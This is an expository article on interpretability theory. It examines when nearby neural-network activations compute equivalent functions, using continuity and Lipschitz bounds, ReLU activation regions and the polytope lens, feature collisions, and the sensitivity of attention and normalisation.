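# When do nearby activations in neural networks compute equivalent functions?

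## What it means for nearby activations to compute the same function

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and an activation is the list at one layer for a given input. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between any two activations of the same layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, constantly use this geometry. They commonly assume that if two inputs produce nearby activations, the rest of the network will process them similarly. This assumption rests on a short mathematical argument that is valid but proves much less than most of its uses require.

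### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

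A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head takes the dot products of that position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors from that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the "values", and adds a linear transformation of the result to the residual stream.

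The other block, the MLP, acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU is a smoother version. A normalisation step (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters either block. After the last layer, another matrix and softmax turn the residual stream into next-token probabilities.

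We write h for the activation at one layer and one position, and c for the context, which is the activations at the other positions. The downstream function F_c(h) is the output that the remaining layers produce from h while c stays fixed. Experimenters can compute it directly by activation patching, in which they run the model on a prompt, overwrite one vector partway through, and let the remaining layers run. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replace the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position of a prompt, with a vector X of their choosing, and record the residual stream at that position after the last layer. Because X need not be a vector that the model would ever produce on real text, F_c is defined for synthetic activations as well as natural ones.

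### The continuity argument

A function is continuous at a point if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by keeping the change in its input small enough. Every standard part of a transformer has this property. Matrix multiplication, ReLU and GELU are continuous, so the MLP is too. Attention is continuous because dot products, softmax and weighted averages are. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and implementations add a small positive constant to the divisor so that it is never zero. The residual stream only requires addition, which is also continuous. A composition of continuous functions is continuous, so F_c is continuous.

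The same checklist proves a lemma in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022), and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) repeats it almost unchanged. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a decoder-only transformer as having continuous value, weight and activation functions. Some theoretical work needs more than continuity. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) lists the conditions under which the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point: smooth activation functions, softmax, causal attention and a positive constant in the normalisation. ReLU does not meet these conditions because it has a kink at zero, but it is continuous, which is enough here.

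The guarantee for nearby activations follows by working backwards. Suppose that the remaining layers are g₁, g₂, …, g_L, applied in that order, and that one is willing to accept a change of at most τ in the final output. Since g_L is continuous, there is some radius around its present input within which its output changes by no more than τ. That radius becomes the tolerance for g_(L−1), which yields a radius for the input of that layer, and so on back to h. At the end of the chain stands a positive radius r such that

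‖h′ − h‖ ≤ r implies ‖F_c(h′) − F_c(h)‖ ≤ τ.

The derivation shows that r is positive, but not how large it is. r may shrink at every step of the chain, and it depends on the starting point. For example, the exponential function is continuous everywhere, but keeping its output within 1 of the starting value allows a move of about 0.69 in either direction from x = 0 and only about 0.000045 from x = 10. In a language model, whether r is large enough to be useful depends on the distance between the activations one wants to compare. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) gives a typical distance of about 50 between two activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small. If r were 0.01 in that model, the guarantee would be true but would not cover any typical pair.

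If a function has a Lipschitz constant, we can use it to find a distance r that any input can move without changing the output by more than a tolerance τ. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, define a function f as Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K, and r = τ/K. For f(x) = 100x, the constant is 100, so an output tolerance of 1 allows the input to move by 0.01. Some continuous functions have no Lipschitz constant. For example, the exponential gets steeper without limit as x increases, and √|x| does so as x approaches zero.

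For a differentiable Lipschitz function, K equals the largest norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) over all inputs. A function can have a constant of 100 because of one steep spot and be almost flat everywhere else, so a large K does not show that small moves from a particular h have large effects. The norm of the Jacobian at h measures that local sensitivity. As Kim and colleagues note, any continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz when its inputs are restricted to a closed and bounded set, with a constant that depends on how large the set is.

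### Why the context must stay fixed

The guarantee compares F_c(h) with F_c(h′), where both activations occur in the same context c. But most comparisons that interest researchers involve two texts, and therefore two contexts.

This matters because of attention. Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's, so what a head adds at the position of h depends on the other positions. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two earlier positions whose values are, for simplicity, the single numbers 2 and 4. The head computes their average, 3. If different earlier text changes those values to 2 and 40 while h and the weights stay the same, the head computes 21, and the later layers receive quite different vectors.

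One can split the difference between two prompts into two parts:

F_c(h) − F_c′(h′) = [F_c(h) − F_c(h′)] + [F_c(h′) − F_c′(h′)].

Continuity keeps the first bracket small when h and h′ are close. The second bracket is the effect of changing the context around the same vector, and it can be large even when h = h′. The argument can be extended to changes of context, since a transformer is continuous in the activations at all positions together. But the activations must then be close at every position that attention reads, and there is no particular reason to expect this of two unrelated passages. The passages must also have the same length, since *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* points out that attention defines a different function for each sequence length.

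The problem may be milder in practice. By a late layer, earlier heads have copied much of the context into h, so nearby activations may tend to come from similar texts. This would have to be tested empirically, because continuity does not imply it.

Experimenters can hold c fixed in different ways. In their illustrative examples, Janiak and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Attention in these models cannot draw on later positions, so all earlier positions have identical activations in both prompts. For unrelated prompts, with activations A and B at the last position, they insert points on the line from A to B into the first prompt only. At the far end of the line, B therefore sits in a context that did not produce it, and the output need not match what the model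 would predict for the second prompt. In some of the experiments in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) remove all context except the marker that opens every sequence, to isolate the effect of the MLPs. This gives a clean measurement, but only for a setting in which attention plays almost no role.

### Measuring closeness

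Two activations can be close on one measure and not on another. Euclidean distance, ‖h − h′‖, is the straight-line distance between them, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences between coordinates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between them, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on direction, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

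The points (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart and have a cosine similarity of 1. The points (100, 0) and (100, 5) are also 5 apart, at an angle of about 3 degrees. For two vectors h and h′ of equal length, the distance is ‖h − h′‖ = 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a distance of about 14 if both vectors have length 100.

Perturbation experiments use both kinds of measure. Heimersheim and Mendel move an activation either in a straight line or along a sphere of constant length, and in the second case they record the size of the move as an angle from 0 to 180 degrees. Finlayson and colleagues write the spherical path as

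γ(θ) = ‖h‖(ĥ cos θ + u sin θ),

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1 and u is a direction at right angles to it. At 0 degrees the path is at h, and at 180 degrees it has reached −h. This θ is the perturbation angle.

Rotation is preferable in transformers because normalisation rescales a vector before each block, which removes much of any change in its length. Finlayson and colleagues report that straight-line paths were difficult for a related reason, because the layers approach a function that only adds a constant when vectors are very long. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the same rotation, called norm-matched perturbation, to separate the effect of direction from that of magnitude.

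Changes in the output also need a measure. Janiak and colleagues use Euclidean distance in the residual stream after the last layer. Heimersheim and Mendel mainly use the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the move. For distributions P and Q, this is the sum over all tokens of P's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The two measures can disagree because shifts of the same size in the last layer's activation can change the probabilities a little or a lot, depending on their direction.

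### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Different prompts practically never lead to exactly the same activation or output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) treats each layer as a real-analytic map and shows that distinct prompts lead to distinct hidden states for all parameter settings outside a set of measure zero. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to output distributions. Both results assume exact real numbers, whereas actual models store numbers to limited precision. Even so, "equivalent" has to mean equivalent up to some tolerance, which could apply to at least three things.

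*Similar output* means that F_c(h) and F_c(h′) are close. Continuity delivers this, within the unknown radius.

Two activations h and h′ have *the same local map* if F_c has the same Jacobian, or nearly the same, at both. The Jacobian J describes how the output responds to a small change v in the activation, so F_c(h + v) is approximately F_c(h) + Jv. If h and h′ have the same local map, adding the same small v to each changes their outputs in nearly the same way, even if the outputs were different before the change.

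*The same mechanism* means that the network computes the two outputs through the same steps, using the same heads and neurons.

Points with the same output can have different local maps, and vice versa. Under f(x) = |x|, the points −0.01 and +0.01 both have an output of 0.01, but the slope is −1 at the first and +1 at the second. Adding 0.005 to both points therefore lowers the first output to 0.005 and raises the second to 0.015. Under f(x) = 100x, all points have the same local map, but the outputs at 0 and 0.05 are 0 and 5. Comparing outputs with a tolerance of 1 would classify the first pair as equivalent and the second as different, while comparing Jacobians would do the opposite.

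A network can use different mechanisms at two nearby activations even when the local map is the same. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can compute f(x) = x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The slope is 1 on both sides of zero, but the first neuron produces the whole output for positive inputs and the second produces it for negative ones. Removing the first neuron would therefore change the output at +0.01 but not at −0.01.

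Published statements of the continuity argument sometimes conflate these meanings. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that networks are approximately smooth, so activations within a small enough region undergo similar transformations, and that representations which undergo similar transformations probably have similar meanings. The second step is about local maps, so it requires the Jacobian to change slowly as well. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, as |x| shows. Black and colleagues also give a separate reason to expect similar local maps in ReLU networks. Crossing from one linear region (a set of inputs that share one affine map) into an adjacent one switches a single neuron on or off, which should change the map only slightly unless the neuron's weights are unusually large. This is plausible for typical boundaries,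 but there may be exceptions.

The position of activations is an even weaker guide to mechanism. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations" rather than the features that the model's own computations use. Activations have statistical structure of their own, much of which may come from the data, and later layers may not use all of it. A comment on the post adds that the gradients of downstream quantities with respect to the activations contain structure absent from the activations themselves. Even if we know h exactly, we still have to differentiate F_c to find the local map there.

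### Inferences that rest on closeness

To label clusters, a researcher groups nearby activations, looks at the inputs that produced each group, and names the group. Black and colleagues did this for the image classifier InceptionV1 and for MLP layers of GPT-2, using a standard clustering algorithm. They found that most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a particular kind of animal, DNA strings or an emotional state. This is decent evidence that inputs people regard as similar produce nearby activations, but it doesn't show what later layers do with the activations in a cluster. Someone who uses a label to predict the model's behaviour needs the outputs to be at least similar across the whole cluster.

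In a nearest-neighbour explanation, a researcher interprets a single activation by retrieving the inputs whose activations lie closest to it and identifying what they have in common. Black and colleagues cite smoothness as the reason these searches work. But the retrieved inputs normally come from other texts, so the inference has to hold across a change of context as well as across a distance, and the radius within which it holds is unknown. Black and colleagues also say the inference would fail under what they call representational divergence, where activations that lie close together at one layer have different meanings for the network, so later layers must move them far apart.

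A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, each with its own direction in activation space, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The rebuilt vector is close to the original but not identical. When researchers put it back into the same prompt, the context is fixed, so whether the model behaves as before depends only on how the error compares with the radius in the error's direction. But a small reconstruction error does not establish that the listed features describe what the model computes. Heimersheim and Mendel worry that an SAE may find a feature because a concept is frequent in the dataset, whether or not the model uses it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also question the assumption that concepts correspond to independent linear directions,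 citing growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved, low-dimensional surfaces instead.

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse requests, Finlayson and colleagues take the average activation over a set of harmful requests and subtract the average over a set of harmless ones. The usual method then adds such a vector at every token position of a layer. This applies an average over many prompts to individual activations that were not included in it. To justify that, the activations must respond similarly to the same added vector, which is a claim about local maps. Similar outputs before the intervention are not enough. Because a steering vector v has a finite length, the responses must also stay similar along the whole path from each activation h to h + v, so equal Jacobians at the starting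 points are not enough either.

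## Proofs about piecewise-linear networks: regions that share one exact map

We can say exactly which activations share a local map in networks that consist only of matrix multiplications, added constants (biases) and ReLU, with no attention or normalisation. The results below apply to intermediate activations as well as to the network's input, because the layers after an activation form a smaller ReLU network that takes that activation as its input.

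### How neurons divide the space

A ReLU neuron with weight vector w and bias b is on for an input x if w·x + b is positive, and off otherwise. In the first layer, the points where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line if the input has two dimensions and a plane if it has three.

Once we know which neurons in a ReLU network are on for a given input, the network reduces to an affine map Wx + k, where W is the network's Jacobian at that input and k is a constant vector. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) computes this map by setting the weights of the off neurons to zero, treating ReLU as the identity for the others, and multiplying the matrices together. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls the list of on and off neurons an activation pattern, and the set of inputs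 that produce it an activation region.

Sattelberg and colleagues work through a network with two neurons:

f(x, y) = 2 ReLU(x + y + 1) − 4 ReLU(x + y) − 1.

It solves a version of the exclusive-or problem, in which both inputs are 1 or −1 and the output should be positive only if they differ. Two neurons allow four patterns:

| Neurons that are on | Where | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | x + y < −1 | −1 |
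| First only | −1 < x + y < 0 | 2x + 2y + 1 |
| Both | x + y > 0 | −2x − 2y + 1 |
| Second only | Nowhere | (−4x − 4y − 1) |

The last pattern never occurs because x + y cannot be above 0 and below −1 at the same time.

The points (0, −0.01) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.02 apart and both have an output of 0.98, but they lie on opposite sides of the boundary x + y = 0. A small increase in x raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. The points (5, −5.5) and (−5, 4.5) are about 14 apart but share exactly the same map.

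In later layers the boundaries can bend. Consider a network with two neurons in the first layer and one in the second:

g(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1).

Where x and y are both positive, the boundary of the outer neuron is the line x + y = 1. Where y is negative, ReLU(y) is zero and the boundary becomes x = 1. Where x is negative, it becomes y = 1. These pieces form one broken line with corners at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it meets the boundaries of the first-layer neurons. Hanin and Rolnick prove more generally that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, a later neuron's boundary is flat within each region of the earlier layers, so it can only bend where it meets an earlier boundary.

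Seven of the eight possible patterns occur in this network. In four of them the outer neuron is off and the output is zero, so these four activation regions share one map and merge into a single linear region. Hanin and Rolnick note that the literature often conflates the two kinds of region. Linear regions, unlike activation regions, are not always convex, but for typical weights the numbers of each are very similar.

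### What is exact inside a region

If h and h′ lie in the same activation region, then

F(h′) − F(h) = W(h′ − h),

and this is an equality, with no error term. The two activations have the same Jacobian, and the same neurons contribute to both outputs. Because the region is convex, the straight path between any two of its points stays inside it. Adding a vector v therefore changes the output by exactly Wv for every activation that remains in the region after the addition. Of the three meanings of "equivalent", only similar output can fail here, since W may be large, but anyone who knows W can calculate the difference.

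Crossing a boundary usually switches one neuron on or off. Let a be the gradient of that neuron's pre-activation, and u the change in the network's output per unit of the neuron's output. The matrices on the two sides differ by the product uaᵀ. The neuron's output is zero at the boundary, so the error from continuing to use the old map starts at zero and is at most t‖a‖‖u‖ at a distance t beyond the boundary.

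Neighbouring regions therefore have similar maps, as Black and colleagues expect, when ‖a‖‖u‖ is small compared with W. Their maps differ sharply in the exclusive-or network, where a = (1, 1) and u = −4, and switching the second neuron reverses the sign of the gradient. In a network with thousands of neurons, switching one would normally change the map much less.

### How many regions trained networks have

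A single layer of m neurons in general position divides an n-dimensional space into C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. This is approximately mⁿ/n! when m is much larger than n. For example, three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. Bent boundaries can produce far more regions, and the maximum number grows exponentially with depth.

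Hanin and Rolnick show that typical networks have far fewer activation regions than the maximum. Under certain conditions on the random weights and biases, they prove that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ⁿ/n!, where n is the input dimension, N is the total number of neurons, and T is a constant that depends on how large the gradients are and how concentrated the biases are. Depth does not appear in the formula. The intuition is easiest to see with a one-dimensional input, where a neuron creates many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. This requires gradients that are very large or carefully coordinated.

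The conditions hold for standard random initialisation, but nothing guarantees that T stays moderate during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions experimentally. They used networks with three layers of 32 neurons (96 in total), for which the theory predicts about 96 regions along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. They trained the networks to memorise partly random labels for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and fully random labels for points in the plane. Although more regions would have helped with these tasks, the counts stayed within a small constant factor of their starting values. This is good evidence for small, fully connected networks. Hanin and Rolnick believed that similar results hold for networks with residual connections, but had not checked the details.

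Even "surprisingly few" regions are a great many when n is large, as it is for any activation of practical interest. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary is more informative. According to *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), Hanin and Rolnick showed that this distance is roughly 1/N in a randomly initialised network with N neurons, and found constants of proportionality near 1 throughout training. Their paper *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) also concludes that the distance stays approximately constant while a network trains on MNIST. With 10,000 neurons, it would be about 0.0001. Two different real inputs will therefore rarely share a region, and Sattelberg and colleagues observe that complex networks typically have more regions than training examples.

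### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues propose using these regions, which they call polytopes, to describe what a network has learned. The more common units of description, neurons and directions in activation space, both have shortcomings. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions do better, but their meaning can depend on scale. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for an image of a cougar, the network's classification changed to cheetah, although the direction at that layer was the same. This can happen in a ReLU network because scaling can switch later neurons on or off, whereas in a fully linear network it would leave the predicted class unchanged.

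They propose that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps, rather than treating each polytope as a separate concept. To compare polytopes, they use a "spline code", a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on in a chosen series of layers. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of neurons whose state differs.

They then tested whether these codes carry meaning. In GPT-2 small, clustering the codes produced groups with recognisable meanings, such as references to figures and tables or spans of time. GPT-2 uses GELU, so its codes do not mark exact regions. However, directions they found with a standard factorisation method also mostly had single meanings. This counts against a strong version of the lens, in which directions would mean different things in different polytopes.

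"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" estimated the density of boundaries between pairs of activations in InceptionV1 by dividing the Hamming distance between their codes by the Euclidean distance between the activations. The density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. This suggests that training places somewhat more boundaries between classes the network has to distinguish. The measure is crude because it counts every neuron equally and misses any neuron that switches twice between the two activations.

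The scaling experiments were less favourable to Black and colleagues' prediction that the class would change where an activation crosses many boundaries. When they scaled activations down, the density of boundaries peaked about halfway to the origin. When they scaled activations up, the class changed repeatedly in areas with few boundaries. They concluded that the evidence only partially supported the prediction. A low density of boundaries evidently doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because one fixed map can still change the output greatly over a long distance.

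### Are single regions informative?

*On polytopes*, a blog post, argues that individual regions are mostly "a geometric form of noise". One of its objections is that listing the regions takes exponential time, since even a single layer that applies ReLU to each of d coordinates has 2ᵈ regions, one for every combination of signs.

The other objection is that the exact position of boundaries is largely arbitrary. If we approximated a sine curve by joining random points on it with straight lines, we would learn almost nothing about the sine function from the lengths of individual segments. The average density of segments is informative, though, because a good approximation needs more segments where the function curves more sharply. On this view, counting boundaries is a rough way of measuring curvature, and measuring it directly would be better. The post cites work by Humayun and colleagues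 that fits this view. They found many regions near the training examples early in training, but later few there and many near the borders between classes.

Commenters defended the study of regions. One argued that piecewise-linear functions are simple and arise naturally as solutions to optimisation problems, so tools designed for them may be useful even if a probabilistic treatment is also needed. Another suggested recording where each boundary lies and how much the derivative changes there, which would fix the main weakness of the Hamming distance. The post's author replied that density is already a proxy for the second derivative, that ReLU is incidental to machine learning, and that a concrete, non-trivial prediction from the theory would be more persuasive.

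We find the objections convincing about single regions. Sattelberg and colleagues provide further support. They clustered the regions of networks trained on MNIST by the similarity of their maps while preserving much of the original performance, so many regions must have been redundant. Janiak and colleagues also report that the stable regions they found in language models are much larger than polytopes. Activations in the same region share the same local map, but activations in different regions can have nearly the same one too.

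### Distant inputs with identical activations

ReLU can also erase differences between inputs. In the exclusive-or network, both neurons output zero whenever x + y is below −1. The points (−1, −1) and (−100, −100) are about 140 units apart, but every later layer would compute the same values for both.

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, call this a feature collision and show that it is common. Take a layer with d inputs and a target input that turns on p of its neurons, with p smaller than d. Another input produces identical outputs at this layer if it satisfies two conditions:

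- Every neuron that is on for the target receives exactly the same number as before.
- Every other neuron receives zero or less.

Each equality in the first condition removes at most one dimension, so at least d − p dimensions remain. The second condition cuts this space with flat boundaries, leaving a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, on which this layer and all later layers compute identical values. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels and a first layer of 256 neurons, at least 528 dimensions remain even if every neuron is on.

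Li and colleagues looked for such polytopes by optimisation, which finds activations that are only nearly equal. For an image of a 7, they found five corners of a polytope and drew 2,000 random mixtures of them. The network classified all of them as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. The corners were on average 1.33 apart, compared with 10.21 for pairs of MNIST images. When they started the search from a different image, they found corners that clearly did not look like 7s to a human, but the network classified mixtures of these corners as 7s with the same confidence.

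The results were similar for VGG-16, a larger image classifier, where the distances between corners were 12–24% of the average distance between images. In one case, altered versions of a photograph of a church produced nearly the same activations as an image of a cleaver. Li and colleagues searched for these inputs deliberately, so the experiments do not measure how often this happens with natural inputs. They still show that a large distance does not prove that a network is computing something different.

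The result only partly carries over to transformers. A ReLU MLP can map two different activations to the same output, but the block adds that output to the residual stream, which still contains the difference between them, so that difference can still affect later layers.

### Why transformers have no exact regions

Smooth activation functions, normalisation and attention prevent most transformers from being piecewise linear. The slope of a smooth activation function such as GELU changes continuously, so it isn't constant on any interval around a typical point. Normalisation rescales its input, so doubling the activation roughly halves the Jacobian of this step. In attention, the input affects both the softmax weights and the values they multiply. Black and colleagues left extending their lens to attention as an open question.

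Balestriero and Baraniuk define a soft version of the regions for smooth activation functions. ReLU selects the larger of two affine maps, 0 and x. The soft version instead takes a weighted average of the two, with weights interpretable as the probability of belonging to each region. Swish, which is x multiplied by the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), gives weight σ(x) to the map x and weight 1 − σ(x) to the map 0. At x = 2 the first weight is 0.881, and at x = 2.1 it is 0.891. Nearby points thus have similar but not identical soft codes, so they are no longer guaranteed to share one exact map.

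Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows that an exact linear description is still possible for one input at a time. For a given sequence of token embeddings x₀*, …, x_k*, he runs the model and then treats certain quantities as constants: the divisor in each normalisation step, the non-linear factor in each activation function, and the softmax weights. Everything that remains is linear in the input. Differentiating it gives one matrix Jᵢ⁺ per token, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, and the model's output vector is

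y* = J₀⁺x₀* + J₁⁺x₁* + … + J_k⁺x_k*.

In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the relative error of this reconstruction was about 10⁻⁶ at standard numerical precision. The matrices were also close to low rank. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their most important output directions corresponded to tokens such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

Despite the paper's title, this result shows very little about nearby activations. For any non-zero vector x and any y, many matrices map x to y, so exactness at a single point is not surprising. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights and have a readable structure.

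Away from that point, a detached Jacobian can be less accurate than the ordinary one. Freezing the factor in Swish at x = 2 gives the map 0.881x, which is exact at 2 but predicts 1.850 at 2.1, where the true value is 1.871. The ordinary derivative at 2 predicts that value correctly to three decimal places. Golden states that the matrices hold only at the input he computed them for, that they change greatly a short distance away, and that the model is not piecewise linear.

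## Proofs about attention and normalisation: where small moves can have large effects

A ReLU network has finitely many regions, each with one fixed matrix, so it has a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest norm among those matrices. Standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant, while normalisation has a large one, which its rate of change approaches when activations are close to zero. Both facts follow from short derivative calculations, which also show where in activation space small moves have large effects.

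### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activations that an attention block receives at n positions. At position i, a head with k-dimensional queries and keys computes a score for every position j that it can attend to:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √k.

An attention head turns the scores s_ij into weights P_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im) and outputs the weighted average Σ_j P_ij W_V x_j. The activation x_i affects this output mainly through its query W_Q x_i, which enters every score.

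Kim and colleagues prove that no Lipschitz constant exists by showing that the derivative of this output can be arbitrarily large. The one-dimensional case contains the whole idea. Suppose that each x_j is a single number, that its value is x_j itself, and that the score is a·x_i·x_j for some non-zero constant a. The output at position i is then the weighted mean m_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, and its derivative with respect to x_i is

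a·Var_i + P_ii + a·x_i·P_ii·(x_i − m_i),

where Var_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j² − m_i² is the variance of the attended numbers. The variance appears because a small change in the query shifts weight from numbers on one side of the mean to numbers on the other, and the shift is greatest for the numbers furthest from the mean.

If x_i = 0, every score is zero and every weight is 1/n, whatever the other numbers are. The last term vanishes, which leaves a derivative of a·Var_i + 1/n. We can make this as large as we like by spreading the other numbers further apart. For the sequence 0, 10, −10 with a = 1, the derivative at the first position is about 67, and moving the first number from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. For 0, 100, −100, the derivative is about 6,667.

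The same argument applies to vectors and to multi-head attention, and Kim and colleagues show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not make attention globally Lipschitz. Five years later, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes standard attention as only locally Lipschitz.

Kim and colleagues also designed a variant, L2 attention, that has a finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix to compute both. Each position's highest score is then its score with itself, which is zero. A token whose key lies at distance r from the query gets a weight of at most exp(−r²/√k), so it adds at most roughly r²·exp(−r²/√k) to the variance. This stays bounded as r grows because the weight shrinks faster than r² grows. The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant grows with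 sequence length n like √n·log n. This guarantee does not apply to GPT-2 or Llama 3, which use dot products.

### Ties between tokens

The proof shows that steep places exist, but a user of the continuity argument also needs to know where they are. With only two attended tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is its score minus the score of the second. Suppose that the first token has the value 10 and the second the value 0:

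| Score gap Δ | Weight on the first token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 8.8 |

Raising the gap from −10 to −6 changes the output by about 0.02, but the same increase from −2 to +2 changes it by 7.6.

A small move in the query can produce such a shift. The gap equals the dot product of the query with the difference between the two keys, divided by √k. With k = 64 and keys that are 80 apart, moving the query by 0.4 in the right direction raises the gap by 4. If the gap starts at −10, the query has to move by 1.0 in that direction to reach a tie.

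If p is the weight on the first token and v₁ and v₂ are the two values, the output changes with the score gap at the rate p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie and about 5,500 times smaller at a gap of −10. The rate is zero if the values are equal. In the one-dimensional setting of the proof, the difference between the tokens determines both how fast the score gap changes and how far apart the values are, so the rate becomes a·p(1 − p)(x₁ − x₂)², which is a times the variance.

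Small changes in the query can therefore have large effects when a head's attention is nearly tied between tokens with different value vectors. They have little effect when the head puts nearly all its weight on one token, or when it splits its weight between two tokens with the same value vector.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) extends part of this analysis to any number of tokens. It proves that the norm of softmax's derivative is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. This bound reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens have half the weight each, and falls to zero as one token's weight approaches 1. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02 it is about 0.04. Softmax's output therefore never changes by more than half as much as the scores. Attention becomes steep when a small move changes the scores a lot, or when the values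 are far apart.

Evenly spread attention can still be sensitive to small changes, even though the bound for n equal weights is only 1/n. The proof of Kim and colleagues uses this situation. Suppose that 500 tokens have the value 10 and another 500 have the value −10, with a weight of 0.001 on each. A small change in the query alters each weight only slightly, but all 500 weights on one side rise together. The variance is 100, the same as with one token on each side, so a tie between two groups can be as sensitive as a tie between two tokens. The bound that Yudin and colleagues derive for a whole attention head accounts for this, since it multiplies the softmax term by the squared norm of the entire sequence, which can grow with n.

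### Bounds for activations of limited length

The derivative can grow without limit only if the activations do. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) say that assuming bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Their reasoning covers natural activations, but an experimenter can insert a synthetic one of any length.

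Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, assume that every activation entering the block has a length of at most R. For attention that cannot look at later positions, as in language models that generate text, they prove that the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices (including the factor 1/√k), and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If attention can look in both directions, 4n + 1 replaces n + 1. For a fixed R, the bound grows like √n with sequence length. For a fixed n it grows like R², which is also how a variance grows when one spreads the tokens apart.

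The two kinds of growth have different causes. Castin and colleagues measure the change over the whole sequence, as the square root of the sum of squared changes at all positions. If every position attends only to the first token, then moving that token by 1 can move all n outputs by 1, for a total change of √n. The attention weights barely change in this case, so the effect comes from the values and doesn't depend on ties.

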